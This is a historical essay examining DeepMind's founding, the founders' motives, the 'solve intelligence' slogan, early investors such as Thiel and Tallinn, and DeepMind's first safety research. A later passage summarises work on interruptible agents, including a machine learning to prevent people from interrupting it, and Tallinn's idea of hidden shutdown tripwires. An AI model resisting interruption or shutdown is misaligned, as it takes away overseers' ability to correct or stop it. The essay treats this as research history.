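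Nobody seems to have published a transcript of the talk. A LessWrong post, *Some Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up*, lists the recording as "Combining systems neuroscience and machine learning: a new approach to AGI". LessWrong readers cared about AGI risk more than almost anyone, but the one who discussed the talk at length didn't mention a warning about it. That reader thought the talk was the best of the Summit and complained only that the camera kept leaving the slides. Hodson doesn't mention a warning either, which is stronger evidence that Hassabis didn't give one, because Hodson's article is about who should control AGI and a warning from Hassabis in 2010 would have been an ideal opening. All of these people could still have missed a passing remark.

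Hassabis could easily have discussed safety, because the routes he compared differ in how safe they seem as well as in their chances of success. People can read rules that other people have written, and a faithful copy of a human brain might keep human feelings, but a machine that learns for itself offers neither reassurance. By all accounts, he judged the routes only by whether they would work. In the same accounts he doesn't promise cures or discoveries either, and nobody concludes from this that he did not care about science. He was talking about method, so his failure to mention danger is only slight evidence that he was unconcerned.

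### Legg's test of intelligence

Legg also spoke at the Summit, under the title "Universal measures of intelligence". Bayesian Investor's *Quantifying Artificial Intelligence* (2010), an attendee's blog post, describes his subject as an "Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient" (AIQ). AIQ was a practical version of the measure in his thesis. No one can run a program in infinitely many environments, so Legg's test ran it in a sample of more than a thousand and scored the results automatically. He had tried it on MC-AIXI, the scaled-down version of AIXI he had described at Birkbeck the previous autumn.

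The test was still rough. Much of the work had been done the week before, and Legg did not specify which environments he was sampling from, saying that doing so would take a fifty-page paper. He argued that the test could be trusted anyway because different subsets of the environments produced roughly similar scores, and because a human who tried a few of them found some easy, some very challenging and some too hard to understand.

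The blogger thought that if researchers recorded the best program's score on the test every year, they could estimate when machines would overtake humans and prepare for it. But someone might also use the score to breed programs, keeping the best performers in each generation and varying them at random. He feared that, with enough computing power, this would produce a superhuman intelligence that was "almost certainly unfriendly to humans". He presents this as his own worry, not as Legg's.

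Legg apparently did not raise the risk in his talk, although it may have come up during his panel with Yudkowsky and Goertzel. He could easily have raised it in the talk. The Lecture List's outline of a public lecture he gave as a postdoctoral researcher, probably the one at Birkbeck, covers much of the same theory and ends with the question "Is building a super intelligent machine a good idea?"

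Legg was certainly worried about AGI, since he had ended a lecture with a nightmare scenario less than ten months before the Summit, yet he seems to have spent his time on stage explaining a test. A worried founder could evidently give a purely technical talk at this conference, so Hassabis's talk is weak evidence that he was unworried. But Legg had put his worry in writing elsewhere, and nothing comparable from Hassabis survives from those years.

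### The history of the slogan

DeepMind's best-known statement of purpose is to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. Hodson writes that the mission was the same in 2010 as in 2019, but he does not cite a document. Hassabis remembers it the same way in a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) introduces and transcribes. Hassabis recalls taking the two steps to British venture capitalists as "literally" the whole business plan. He says that people were "quite confused" but that "we really meant it."

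No surviving public text from 2010 seems to contain the slogan. Hassabis did not use it in his interview that August, where he spoke of getting to AGI. UCL ELLIS's *General Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the abstract of a talk he gave in May 2014, four months after the sale to Google, describes progress "towards general AI" but does not contain the slogan either. At some point after the sale, DeepMind's website gave the company's mission as "Solve Intelligence", with no second step.

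The full slogan was in circulation by the spring of 2015, when Hassabis spoke at Zeitgeist, a Google conference. 33rd Square's *Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reports his claim there that physicists would find a theory of everything only after someone had solved intelligence, and the news site IBTimes UK quotes the full slogan. An interview in the Deccan Herald has almost the same words and dates from 2015 or 2016, since Hassabis was 39 at the time.

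The mission statement also had another ending after the sale. WARC's *Intelligence is an engineering problem*, a profile of Suleyman, describes the staff as working to "solve intelligence and make the world a better place", and DeepMind's profile on the careers site Escape the City uses similar wording. Neither page has a date. A later description of the company, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, has a third ending.

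| Date | Where | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | Hassabis at Zeitgeist, in IBTimes UK | "solve intelligence and use it to solve everything else" |
| 2015 or 2016 | Hassabis in the Deccan Herald | "solve intelligence, and then use that to solve everything else" |
| After January 2014 | Profile of Suleyman in WARC | "solve intelligence and make the world a better place" |
| After January 2014 | Recruitment page on Escape the City | "Solve intelligence. Use it to make the world a better place." |
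| December 2019 | Company post by Hassabis | "unlock answers to the world's biggest questions by understanding and recreating intelligence itself" |
| Undated | DeepMind text on the Lifeboat Foundation site | "solve intelligence, to advance science and benefit humanity" |

The gap of more than four years before the first dated use is only weak evidence against Hassabis's memory, because a start-up that pitched in private and had nothing to sell would have left few public texts. He probably said something similar to investors in 2010, since the interview from that August shows that the first step was already his aim. The second step is less certain, and it is the part that bears on motive because it gives the reason for building AGI.

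### What each founder could mean by it

Hassabis says he used "solving intelligence" to mean building AGI and, ideally, understanding the mind along the way. "Everything else" meant science and medicine. Physics was his favourite subject at school, but he found it had too many big questions for one lifetime, so he decided to build a tool that would help scientists with all of them. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), an interview with his Google colleague James Manyika, he describes himself as "haunted" since childhood by questions such as what time and gravity are.

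He also told the Stanford audience that if DeepMind had failed, he would have found another way to do the same work, perhaps at a university. This is a recollection from 2026 and calls for caution, but hindsight would have led him to emphasize risk. In the same conversation he worried about a "race to the bottom" among AI companies, and he could easily have said that he founded DeepMind to prevent one. He gave curiosity as his reason instead, which supports the science-first account.

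Suleyman had dropped out of a degree in philosophy and theology to set up his helpline, according to *Google DeepMind*, a trade-press profile of the company. Given that history, he would naturally take "everything else" to mean poverty, illness and injustice more than the nature of time. The version that ends with making the world a better place suits him, and it appears in the profile devoted to him. He ran the applied side of DeepMind, and later its health division.

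The social purpose may also go back to the conversation in which Hassabis told Suleyman that the world needed grand simulations. Hodson dates it too early, but something like it probably took place later, since Hassabis tried to put such a simulation into his game *Republic: The Revolution*. Like the slogan, the idea was to build a powerful general tool, in this case a working model of society, and then apply it to whatever needs solving. If the conversation happened as reported, Hassabis was interested in social problems before DeepMind existed, and the division of labour between Hassabis the scientist and Suleyman the reformer was less clear than it seems. Hodson quotes an *Observer* interview in which Hassabis included climate change and macroeconomics among the subjects he expected AGI to master.

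The first step, solving intelligence, may have been enough for Legg. Five years before DeepMind was founded, Legg and Hutter (2005) wrote in *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* that their definition of intelligence also "describes what we want to achieve in machines". Building a machine that scored highly on their measure would literally solve intelligence, whatever anyone then did with it.

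The slogan was vague enough for all three founders to agree on and to adapt. The Guardian's review of Mallaby's biography reports that their stated mission shifted with the audience. The surviving versions are consistent with this. Hassabis talked about physics at a Google conference, while readers of a careers site were told that they could improve the world. The pitch is therefore poor evidence of any founder's deepest motive, because each listener may have heard the reason most likely to persuade them. The plan to build AGI was the part that stayed the same from the 2010 interview onwards.

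### The slogan as an argument

The argument behind the slogan is that people make slow progress on problems as different as disease, energy shortages and open questions in physics because human minds are limited. A machine with general intelligence could work on all of them, so the best way to solve even one is to build the machine first. *Google DeepMind* quotes Hassabis calling this "potentially a meta-solution to any problem".

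How much AGI would speed up research depends on how far intelligence is the bottleneck. Suppose a cure for some disease needs fifty more years of research at the present pace, and AGI will take twenty years to build. Thirty years of research would then remain. If AGI made all of it ten times faster, it would take three years, and the cure would arrive after 23 years instead of fifty. But suppose half of the remaining work consists of trials in which doctors must wait to see how patients do. AGI could not shorten those fifteen years. The other fifteen would shrink to one and a half, so the cure would arrive after 36.5 years, and AGI would save 13.5 years instead of 27.

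A lack of data can also limit progress. AlphaFold is the best example in support of the slogan, but it learned from about 150,000 protein structures that biologists had worked out over several decades with expensive equipment. Hassabis looks for three things before he applies present-day AI to a scientific problem. The problem must amount to a search through a vast number of possibilities. It must have enough data, or a good enough simulator, for a system to learn what the possibilities look like. It must also have a clear objective, such as winning a game of Go or finding the shape in which a protein has the least free energy.

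Many social problems fail the last of these conditions. People disagree about what a fair society would be, so no one can define a score for a machine to maximise. Even where they agree on the aim, those who would lose from a solution can block it, however clever it is. The argument is therefore weakest for the purposes Suleyman cared about most. A defender could answer that Hassabis's conditions apply to today's techniques, and that an AGI would cope with thin data and vague aims at least as well as a human expert does. But this addresses the lack of data better than it addresses political opposition.

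The order of the steps is also open to question. AlphaFold, which is not an AGI, solved a famous problem in biology before anyone had solved intelligence. Someone who wanted to cure diseases might therefore have done better to build specialised systems from the start. Hassabis would presumably reply that AlphaFold grew out of general research. He told the Stanford audience that his team began it as soon as they came home from AlphaGo's match in Seoul, and it used some of the same ideas.

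The slogan's weak point on AGI risk is the phrase "use it", which assumes, without saying so, that people will be able to direct AGI. Intelligence in Legg's sense is skill at achieving goals of any kind, so a company could solve intelligence and still have a machine with the wrong goals. In the example of the disease, a 10% chance that nobody can control the AGI is also a 10% chance of losing both the cure and the patients. Legg, one of the founders, understood by 2008 that the second step did not follow from the first.

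### Why the danger was missing

The slogan may have no condition about control because the founders, or at least Hassabis, gave control little thought. Or they may have thought about it but could not say so in a field where AGI itself sounded absurd.

There is good evidence that the mission sounded absurd. In a message to his staff, Hassabis (2023) recalled that many people in 2010 regarded general AI as far-fetched science fiction. His pitch contained only good news, which confused the venture capitalists. Hodson writes that even at the Summit, Hassabis hesitated before saying "AGI". Five years later, when Hassabis had Google's backing, the interviewer in the Deccan Herald still thought that his mission would be "laughable" from almost anyone else.

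Fear of ridicule better explains why Hassabis kept quiet about the risk from AGI with ordinary investors than why he did so at the Summit. The Singularity Institute ran the conference and Yudkowsky spoke there, so few audiences were less likely to laugh at a warning about AGI. Hassabis may have been thinking of neuroscientists who would see the recording, or of Thiel, whom he had come to meet and wanted to impress with a plausible plan. Or he may just have found the brain more interesting.

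The slogan also stayed the same once ridicule had become less of a threat. At Zeitgeist in 2015 Hassabis compared DeepMind to the Apollo programme. President Kennedy's 1961 goal for that programme, landing a man on the Moon "and returning him safely to the Earth", shows that a short mission can include a condition about safety. DeepMind did eventually add such a condition to its descriptions of itself. The text on the Lifeboat Foundation site mentions "safe" systems and AGI "guided by safety and ethics". By 2020 the company was telling visitors to ACL, a conference on language technology, that safety and ethics were "the highest priority".

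The public wording about safety came well after the public wording about solving everything, which gives some support to the later-framing account. But the founders were acting on safety before their public wording reflected it. If Hodson's source is right, they had signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before Google completed the purchase, yet in 2015 Hassabis was still repeating a slogan that didn't mention safety. The absence of safety from the slogan in 2010 is therefore weak evidence that he did not care about the danger. It is somewhat better evidence about his purpose, because if he had been building AGI mainly to avert a catastrophe, he would have had to leave his main reason out of his own mission statement, and keep leaving it out after he became famous.

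## Thiel and the other early investors

In 2010 DeepMind's founders needed money to build a machine that most investors thought impossible. According to Tremendous' *Why Almost Every Investor Passed on DeepMind* (2026), a post on an angel investor's blog, almost everyone Hassabis approached said no, and he later recalled that finding the first money was "very hard". The blogger thinks the refusals were reasonable, since the company had no product or revenue. The blogger writes of countless investors, but McDowell mentions only "a few venture capitalists", so Hassabis may have asked fewer people than the post suggests.

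The first large investor was Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal who ran the venture capital firm Founders Fund. DeepMind's founders reached him through the Singularity Institute, whose leaders feared AGI more than almost anyone else did at the time. Thiel's public statements before he met the founders suggest that he mainly wanted AGI to come sooner. If he instead shared the institute leaders' fear, he may have backed DeepMind because its founders promised to be careful, which would support the safety-first account.

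### How the founders reached Thiel

Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion* (2023) retells Hassabis's own version, which he gave to the New York Times that year. He knew that Thiel loved chess, so he prepared an opening remark about it for a party at Thiel's home. He told Thiel that the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, although the two pieces have the same value. "I was preparing for that meeting for a year," Hassabis said. Thiel agreed to see him, Legg and Suleyman the next day.

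In Hodson's account, however, Hassabis spent the year trying to get invited to the Singularity Summit, and his lecture there was an "alibi" because his real aim was to get one minute with Thiel. Hassabis had refused to speak to Hodson, who relied on 25 other people, most of them anonymous. "Alibi" is therefore either Hodson's or someone else's view of Hassabis's motives.

In other accounts, Yudkowsky made the introduction. The *Book review* of Mallaby's biography on the blog Millicosm says that Legg brought Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who then introduced them both to Thiel. Hagey's biography of Altman and *DoomsdAI*, a profile of Yudkowsky in the newspaper DT Next, also credit him with the introduction. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the institute, write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that the institute introduced Hassabis and Legg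 to "their first major funder" at a conference it organised.

| Account | How the founders got to Thiel | What took a year |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, in Business Insider | A party at Thiel's home and a remark about chess | Preparing for the meeting |
| Hodson | A lecture at the Summit, given for the sake of a minute with Thiel | Getting the invitation to speak |
| Mallaby, in *Book review* | Legg knew Yudkowsky, and Yudkowsky knew Thiel | Not mentioned |
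| Yudkowsky and Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | An introduction at the institute's conference | Not mentioned |

Most of this fits into one sequence. Legg's contacts helped the founders get to the Summit, Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel, Hassabis made his remark about chess, and the three founders gave their pitch the next day. This works if Thiel's party was one of the social events around the Summit, which would explain why Yudkowsky remembers a conference and Hassabis remembers a house. The two versions of the year are also compatible, since getting invited to the Summit would have been a large part of preparing to meet Thiel.

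The versions differ mainly over who deserves the credit. In Hassabis's version, he won Thiel over by careful preparation, and Yudkowsky does not appear. But someone probably did introduce them. Legg had known Yudkowsky for at least two years, and Yudkowsky now regrets the introduction, which makes him unlikely to have invented it. He could still have had a motive to invent it, since saying he helped to start DeepMind claims a large place in history, even if he says it with regret. The chess story could be true even if there was an introduction, which would have given Hassabis his minute with Thiel but left him to decide what to say.

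Accounts also differ on how fast Thiel decided. In a 2017 talk quoted by Business Insider, Hassabis said that Thiel "decided to invest within the first meeting", while Hagey writes that he took weeks. But Hassabis went on to say that Thiel had never invested outside the United States and that "eventually we convinced him" there were good reasons to be in London, which hints at a delay. Thiel may have liked the idea at once and taken some weeks to accept the location and agree terms.

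Hodson wrote in 2019 that Hassabis had never explained why he wanted Thiel's backing in particular. One likely reason is that Thiel, who was helping to pay for the Singularity Summit, already took AGI seriously. Hassabis had to argue to most investors that AGI was possible before he could argue that his company might build it, but he could skip that step with Thiel.

### The sums

Hodson reports that DeepMind raised £2m in its first round and that £1.4m of it, or 70%, came from Thiel. Business Insider gives Thiel's investment as about $2.25m. The two reports almost certainly describe the same investment, since £1.4m comes to $2.24m at roughly $1.60 to the pound, close to the exchange rate at the time.

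Mallaby gives a third figure. He told the podcaster Tim Ferriss that Founders Fund put in $2 million "at a four million valuation" and so got half the company. The $2 million is probably a rounded version of the same sum, and it presumably came from Thiel's fund rather than from Thiel personally. But it is doubtful that this bought half the company. At $1.60 to the pound, the whole £2m round was worth $3.2m. If the $4m valuation included that money, the new investors together owned 80% of the company, leaving the founders only 20%. If it didn't, the company was worth $7.2m after the round, and Thiel's share was about 31%. The second reading is more plausible, unless the other investors paid a different price.

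The founders started DeepMind with Thiel's money, and Founders Fund got a large share of the company in return. According to Hodson, Thiel and other early investors made a 5,000% return when Google bought DeepMind for $600m in 2014.

### What Thiel wanted

Thiel had described his hopes for AGI in public at the Singularity Summit in New York in October 2009, ten months before he met the founders. According to *Machine Intelligence*, Myers's (2009) report for Forbes, he told the audience that the Singularity was the most important economic, political and technological question they had to answer. Barely a year into the financial crisis, he said that the country was going through a technology crisis, not an economic or housing recession.

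Thiel's argument started from credit. A bank lends only if it expects the borrower to be able to repay, and it bases that expectation on past growth. If many loans go bad together, lenders must have been wrong about growth. For example, if lenders assume that incomes will rise by 3% a year for twenty years, they expect borrowers to end up about 80% richer. If incomes rise by only 1% a year, borrowers end up about 22% richer, and many of them cannot repay. Thiel thought that technology had failed to produce the growth that lenders and borrowers had counted on.

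Hodson adds that Thiel told the same conference he most feared that the Singularity would take too long to come, not that robots would rise up, because the world needed new technology to ward off economic decline. Hodson was writing ten years later and Myers does not report this remark, but it follows from the argument she does report, in which AGI is the cure for a stagnant economy and the danger is getting it late. Legg had the opposite worry, and told his audience at Birkbeck in the same month as Thiel's talk that AGI might arrive before anyone had a practical theory of how to make it safe.

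Thiel had also given the Singularity Institute more than $100,000 by the time of Myers's report. His donations may have reflected worry about AGI, since the institute did research on Friendly AI, or support for the Summit, which the institute also ran and which spread the idea that AGI was coming. Thiel may have thought that AGI was both dangerous and urgent, in which case what he said in 2009 shows which concern was stronger.

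Thiel's way of investing gave him another reason to back DeepMind, one that had little to do with AGI. In a passage that Ferriss read out, Mallaby's book explains that most venture capital firms vote on each investment, so a few doubtful partners can block it. Thiel thought voting would leave Founders Fund with middling companies that nobody objected to, whereas nearly all the profit in venture capital comes from a few improbable successes. He therefore encouraged partners to back ideas that others found absurd. The LessWrong *Book review* of the biography agrees that he was comfortable with DeepMind in 2010 partly because it was such an unpopular bet.

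An investor of this kind doesn't need to believe that a company will probably succeed. A return of 5,000% means getting back 51 times the original stake, so such a bet breaks even if it succeeds once in 51 attempts. If Thiel had foreseen that return, a 2% chance of success would have been enough to justify the risk. The company didn't have to build AGI to succeed, either. The early investors made their profit when Google bought it, long before anyone had built AGI.

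### Nosek and the later rounds

Mallaby told Ferriss that Thiel was interested in DeepMind but kept his distance, while Luke Nosek, his partner at Founders Fund, "falls in love with Demis". Nosek had been on the early PayPal team. He had pressed Founders Fund to put ever more money into SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, and by 2010 he was looking for another founder like Musk.

Hassabis insisted on staying in London, which Nosek's partners thought absurdly remote. Nosek offered to fly there for board meetings and got the investment approved. In Mallaby's account, Nosek was won over by Hassabis himself, a former chess prodigy who had wanted to build powerful AI since he was about seventeen. Mallaby does not mention the danger of AGI as a reason for Nosek's enthusiasm.

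Thiel described Hassabis to Mallaby in similar terms, saying that founders with a mission tend to have one company inside them and that "for Demis, it was to build AGI". Thiel heard the original pitch, so he is one of the few outside witnesses to what the founders said in private in 2010, and he remembers Hassabis as fixed on building AGI. His memory is imperfect evidence, because he spoke to Mallaby more than a decade later and by his own account looks for this kind of obsession in founders. But he had no obvious reason to leave out a warning about AGI if Hassabis had made one.

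Start-ups usually raise money in increasingly large rounds, known as series A, B and C. The lead investor negotiates the price and usually puts in the most, and others invest on the same terms. Founders Fund readily led DeepMind's first round because $2 million was a small amount for it. As the sums grew, Nosek's partners at the fund began to ask whether there would ever be a product. Hassabis told Mallaby that the question exasperated him. He thought AGI would transform or replace every existing product, so anyone who asked which one DeepMind planned to sell had not understood what AGI was.

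He could have given a more ordinary answer, since Hodson reports that he had sketched out a business in which DeepMind would design games and use the income to pay for research. His impatience with the question suggests that he thought of products mainly as a way to fund the research. This fits the science-first account, although a founder who was building AGI to keep it out of careless hands might have been just as impatient.

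By late 2012 Thiel no longer wanted to invest. According to the LessWrong *Book review*, he thought DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer can understand the first complaint but calls the second "bizarre", since hardly anyone was trying to build AGI in 2012. But the reputation of neural networks had risen that year, after AlexNet, a program from Hinton's laboratory in Toronto, showed how well they could recognise images. Companies began to compete for the people who understood them. Thiel may have meant that the field was becoming crowded, even if AGI was still a fringe idea.

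Mallaby told Ferriss that Nosek had promised Hassabis that Founders Fund would lead the series C round, but that at the last minute the firm declined to lead and only contributed. It is therefore too strong to say that the firm "refused to invest further", though the phrase is accurate for Thiel's own view.

This retreat tells us something about Thiel's motive. If he had backed DeepMind because he feared AGI and trusted these founders to build it carefully, growing competition would have been a reason to give them more money, because careless rivals were getting stronger. If he wanted AGI sooner, he had less need to invest once other people were paying for it, though he would still have welcomed more money for DeepMind. If he was looking for ideas that everybody else undervalued, he would have lost interest once they stopped undervaluing this one, which is close to the reason he gave.

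### Tallinn, who was afraid

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, is the early investor whose fear of AGI is best documented. He took no part in DeepMind's first funding round, but his investment fund joined the second and third and ended up with about 1% of the company. People sometimes credit him and Thiel with getting DeepMind started, an account he has corrected.

In 2011, GiveWell, which advises donors on which charities to support, was assessing the Singularity Institute. GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky questioned Tallinn about the institute by telephone and email, and the two edited the record together (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). In percentage terms, Tallinn put the chance of humanity "dying from an AGI disaster in double digits". He compared the situation to having a terminal illness, where the aim is to save one's life, not to improve it a little.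 He would have liked the institute to build practical safety tools, such as "tripwires" that an AGI could not detect and that would shut it down if it behaved unexpectedly.

Karnofsky doubted that the institute's work would matter. He imagined an AGI that worked like Google Maps, which displays a route and leaves the user to decide whether to drive it. The AGI could predict the results of every possible action and report the best one without doing anything itself. He thought such a system would be dangerous in the hands of a greedy or malicious user, but that a well-meaning user would be safe with it and would not need a theory of Friendly AI.

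Tallinn replied that this safety would not last. Someone could turn the system into an agent by adding a short program that automatically carried out its advice. Its operators would also be tempted to ask it how to improve its own code, because that would be the easiest way to make it more powerful. And if several groups had such systems, each would be under pressure to reduce the time its system spent waiting for a human to respond. Karnofsky accepted that the short program was probably easy to write and that competition would create pressure. But he expected the first group with such a system to get so far ahead that the others would hardly matter, and he doubted that the group would let its system rewrite itself.

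If Tallinn was right, even a safe design depends on the people who own it, because they can easily make it unsafe. This gave him a reason to care about who ran the leading AGI projects as well as the theory. He told Karnofsky that the world needed many more safety-conscious research groups, "be they commercial or not", and that he knew of only two to five, which he did not name. He also said he would look to "neuroscientists and AGI startups", and to Google among the large companies, to see where AGI might come from. DeepMind was an AGI start-up run by a neuroscientist, and Google later bought it.

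Tallinn's reasoning resembles Legg's 2009 plan for an organisation that would back several AGI teams and develop ideas about safety in the background. Tallinn thought that "a diversity of research teams and tactics" would produce the best answers, and he saw nothing wrong with a start-up selling products along the way. For someone with these beliefs, investing in DeepMind could be a safety measure, because it would help a group he thought careful, or at least let him raise the subject with its founders. But his 1% gave him very little formal power, and he could not have outvoted Hassabis and the larger investors.

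Musk also acquired a small stake. The LessWrong *Book review* reports that he tried to buy the whole company in early 2014, "allegedly to safeguard it for humanity". That was the reason he gave for the bid, and he may have had others for the original investment. He also bragged about his stake to Larry Page, one of Google's founders, which helped bring DeepMind to Google's attention. If Musk wanted to keep AGI away from large corporations, telling Page was a very poor choice, though he may not have thought of Google as a danger at the time.

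### From the investors' motives to the founders'

One argument that the founders cared about more than science is based on their funding. Legg and Hassabis could have looked for money anywhere, but they went to a conference run by people who thought AGI might kill everyone. One of those people introduced them to their main investor. Tallinn, who had the same fear, bought shares later. According to this argument, founders who cared only about science would have had no reason to associate with these people.

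But they did have a reason, because few other people would take them seriously. Ariel Rabkin, a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley who had not attended the 2009 Summit, told Myers that no colleague there or elsewhere had ever mentioned the Singularity. An entrepreneur who wanted to build AGI, whatever the motive, needed an investor who thought it was possible, and such investors gathered at the Summit. Two hedge fund managers had flown from London to the 2009 Summit because they thought the Singularity mattered to their long-term investments.

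The people at these conferences disagreed about whether AGI was something to fear. Michael Vassar, then president of the Singularity Institute, told Myers that humans living after the Singularity would be "as powerless as jellyfish". On the same programme, Kurzweil looked forward to brain implants that would sharpen everyone's memory, and the audience applauded wildly. Founders would have found people there who shared their aims, whether they wanted to prevent a catastrophe or bring about a golden age sooner.

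Legg's presence alone is also enough to explain the connection. Hassabis would still have met Yudkowsky through him even if Hassabis had never thought about AGI risk. A commenter on *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities*, a LessWrong post about whether warnings about AI have sped up its development, concludes from Legg's dealings with the institute that Legg and the LessWrong community had common intellectual origins, rather than that one influenced the other.

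The choice of Thiel counts slightly against the safety-first account. Thiel had said at the previous Summit that he wanted the Singularity to come sooner, and Hassabis, who spent a year preparing to meet him, probably knew this. Founders who mainly wanted to slow AGI down, or to keep it from anyone reckless, would have had some reason to hesitate before giving him a large share of their company. But on the safety-first account, the founders wanted to build AGI first, not to delay it. A careful group with that aim needs money quickly and has to take it from whoever offers it, and in 2010 hardly anyone but Thiel did.

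Tallinn's investment is more informative, because he had the least reason to fund an AGI company for its own sake. Somebody who gives AGI a double-digit chance of killing him will not fund its development lightly. He may have questioned the founders and concluded that they took the danger seriously, in which case his investment is indirect evidence that they did. But he may also have bought shares to influence people he thought were not careful enough, which would not count in the founders' favor. His remarks to Karnofsky slightly support the first explanation, since he spoke of wanting more groups that were already conscious of safety. However, he could have got the impression that the founders were safety-conscious from Legg alone.

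The founders may also have told each investor what he wanted to hear. They described their mission differently to different audiences, and Thiel and Tallinn wanted such different things from AGI that a single pitch would be unlikely to appeal to both. If Hassabis talked to Thiel about speed and Legg talked to Tallinn about safety, each investor could have invested in good faith with a different idea of the company.

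### Yudkowsky's regret

Two years before making the introduction, Yudkowsky had argued against Legg's plan to build AGI without waiting for a proof of safety. He nonetheless helped Legg meet the investor most likely to fund it. Perhaps he didn't expect much to come of a tiny company in London, or thought that if somebody was going to try to build AGI, it had better be somebody who at least accepted that safety was a problem.

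Yudkowsky and Soares now count the introduction among the effects of their institute's work that they regard with "ambivalence or regret". They list it alongside Sam Altman's claim that Yudkowsky was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. In a February 2023 post quoted by the newsletter Smoking Robot, Altman also wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", partly by helping DeepMind get funded when hardly anyone would discuss AGI seriously. Yudkowsky had been accusing companies like Altman's of endangering everyone, so Altman had a motive to exaggerate in answering him.

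Whether Yudkowsky should regret helping Hassabis meet Thiel depends on what would have happened otherwise. Hassabis might well have met Thiel anyway. He had already spent a year trying to reach Thiel and had a place on the Summit's programme, and Nosek was looking for a founder like him. But nearly every other investor had turned Hassabis down, so without Thiel, DeepMind might not have existed.

Several people in the LessWrong discussion argue that warnings about AGI made little difference because commercial pressure would have led to AGI sooner or later. This argument is stronger for the years after ChatGPT than for 2010, when there was almost no commercial pressure to build AGI. A single introduction could matter a great deal then, and this one led to most of DeepMind's first funding, for a founder whose plan Yudkowsky had already rejected.

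## What DeepMind did about safety: hiring, research and the 2014 sale

In the three years or so before Google bought DeepMind, the founders seem to have spent nearly all of Thiel's money on making programs more capable. But when they negotiated the sale, they asked for an ethics board with power over any AGI they built, and for a ban on military use of their work. They then tried for about six years to get stronger guarantees, but failed.

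### Recruitment and research before the sale

Legg told TIME that he raised AGI and its dangers with job applicants to find people who were comfortable thinking far beyond the technology of the day. He said many people found such talk "completely bonkers".

By this account, Legg was testing applicants for open-mindedness more than for caution. Someone who thought AGI was near and harmless could have passed, while a careful engineer who thought it was science fiction might have failed. Still, Legg did not hide the danger from people he wanted to hire, although competing for scarce talent gave him some reason to. His account does not show that DeepMind hired anyone to work on safety.

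The company published little before the sale. Its best-known paper from those years is *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues released in December 2013. Their program learned seven Atari games from the pixels on the screen, with the score as its reward. It beat earlier programs at six of the games and an expert human player at three. Two years earlier, Legg and Joel Veness had published a paper on the AIQ test, the measure of machine capability that Legg presented at the Singularity Summit. Neither paper is about how to keep capable machines under control.

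This thin record could mean that the founders didn't care much about safety. Legg's 2009 plan could also explain it, since he wanted to leave most of the safety work until a design came close to success. Some work may also have stayed private. Legg feared that too much attention to AGI could start a secret arms race, and Hodson reports that the company later put papers through several layers of internal approval, partly to avoid scaring the public with the prospect of AGI.

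The silence before 2014 is therefore consistent with either indifference to safety or Legg's plan. What happened next is better evidence, because the plan required safety research to grow once the programs started to work. By the end of 2013, DeepMind had part of what Legg had named in 2011 as a sign that AGI was near. The Atari program learned from raw perception, but it learned each game from scratch and carried nothing over to the next. Its skill was also brittle. Hodson writes that the program would have failed at *Breakout* if someone had moved the paddle even slightly higher. If Legg meant what he had written, he should have begun to pay more attention to safety at about this time, without yet treating AGI as imminent.

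### The first safety research

DeepMind's earliest well-known paper on AGI safety is *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. They asked how to stop a learning machine from changing its behaviour to avoid interruption.

Suppose a robot earns 10 points for a day of fetching boxes from a yard and 6 points for a day of sorting boxes indoors. It can't predict the weather. It rains on half the days, and if the robot has gone out, someone carries it inside before it earns anything. Going out therefore earns an average of 5 points a day, so the robot learns to stay indoors every day, although its owner would rather it fetched boxes. A more capable machine might instead learn to stop people from interrupting it.

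Orseau and Armstrong wanted a machine that learns as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. They found that Q-learning, the method behind the Atari program, already does this. It rates the choice to go outside by the best thing the robot could do there, and that stays the same even if a person carries the robot back in. Another common method, Sarsa, rates the choice by what the robot actually does next, so interruptions distort its estimate, but a small change to the method corrects this. They also showed that a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, like the one Legg had studied in his thesis, could be made safe to interrupt in the same sense.

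This solves only a small part of the problem of controlling an AGI, but it is clearly about AGI risk, because a program that plays Atari games cannot stop people from switching it off.

Legg co-wrote *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) with other DeepMind researchers and with Paul Christiano and others at OpenAI. The researchers showed people pairs of short video clips of a program's behaviour and asked which clip came closer to what they wanted. A second program learned to predict these choices, and its predictions became the first program's reward. With about 900 comparisons, people taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which it is hard to write a reward by hand. The method is relevant to a gap in Legg's definition of intelligence, which leaves open whether a reward stands for anything good. Hodson points out that waiting for human judgements gives up some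 of the speed and scale of pure computation.

By 2023, Legg was leading a technical team on AGI safety. TIME described the team's purpose as making powerful systems behave as their creators intend. TIME doesn't say when the team was formed, but the papers suggest that the work had begun by 2016.

The timing fits Legg's plan, since safety research appeared within a few years of the first striking results. It also fits the account in which safety was a later framing, because by 2016 concern about AGI had become more respectable and DeepMind had Google's money. However, a company that only wanted to look responsible could have chosen research that was easier to advertise than proofs about Q-learning, and Legg had cared about safety for a decade.

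He was still following the same order of work in 2023. He told TIME that there was nothing special about the methods Google DeepMind was using to make its new Gemini model behave, and that "more interesting alignment techniques" might become necessary one or two generations later. He put the chance that researchers would have solved the problem by 2028 at 70%, and still gave AGI an even chance of arriving by the same year. Leaving safety until late in the schedule carries the risk that AGI arrives with the problem unsolved. If the two events were independent, his estimates would imply a 15% chance of that happening by 2028. They are probably not independent, since progress towards AGI also gives safety researchers better systems to study.

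### The terms of the sale

According to Hodson, Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating with Google. DeepMind had plenty of cash and did not have to sell, but Google could offer far more computing power. Reported prices range from $400m to $650m.

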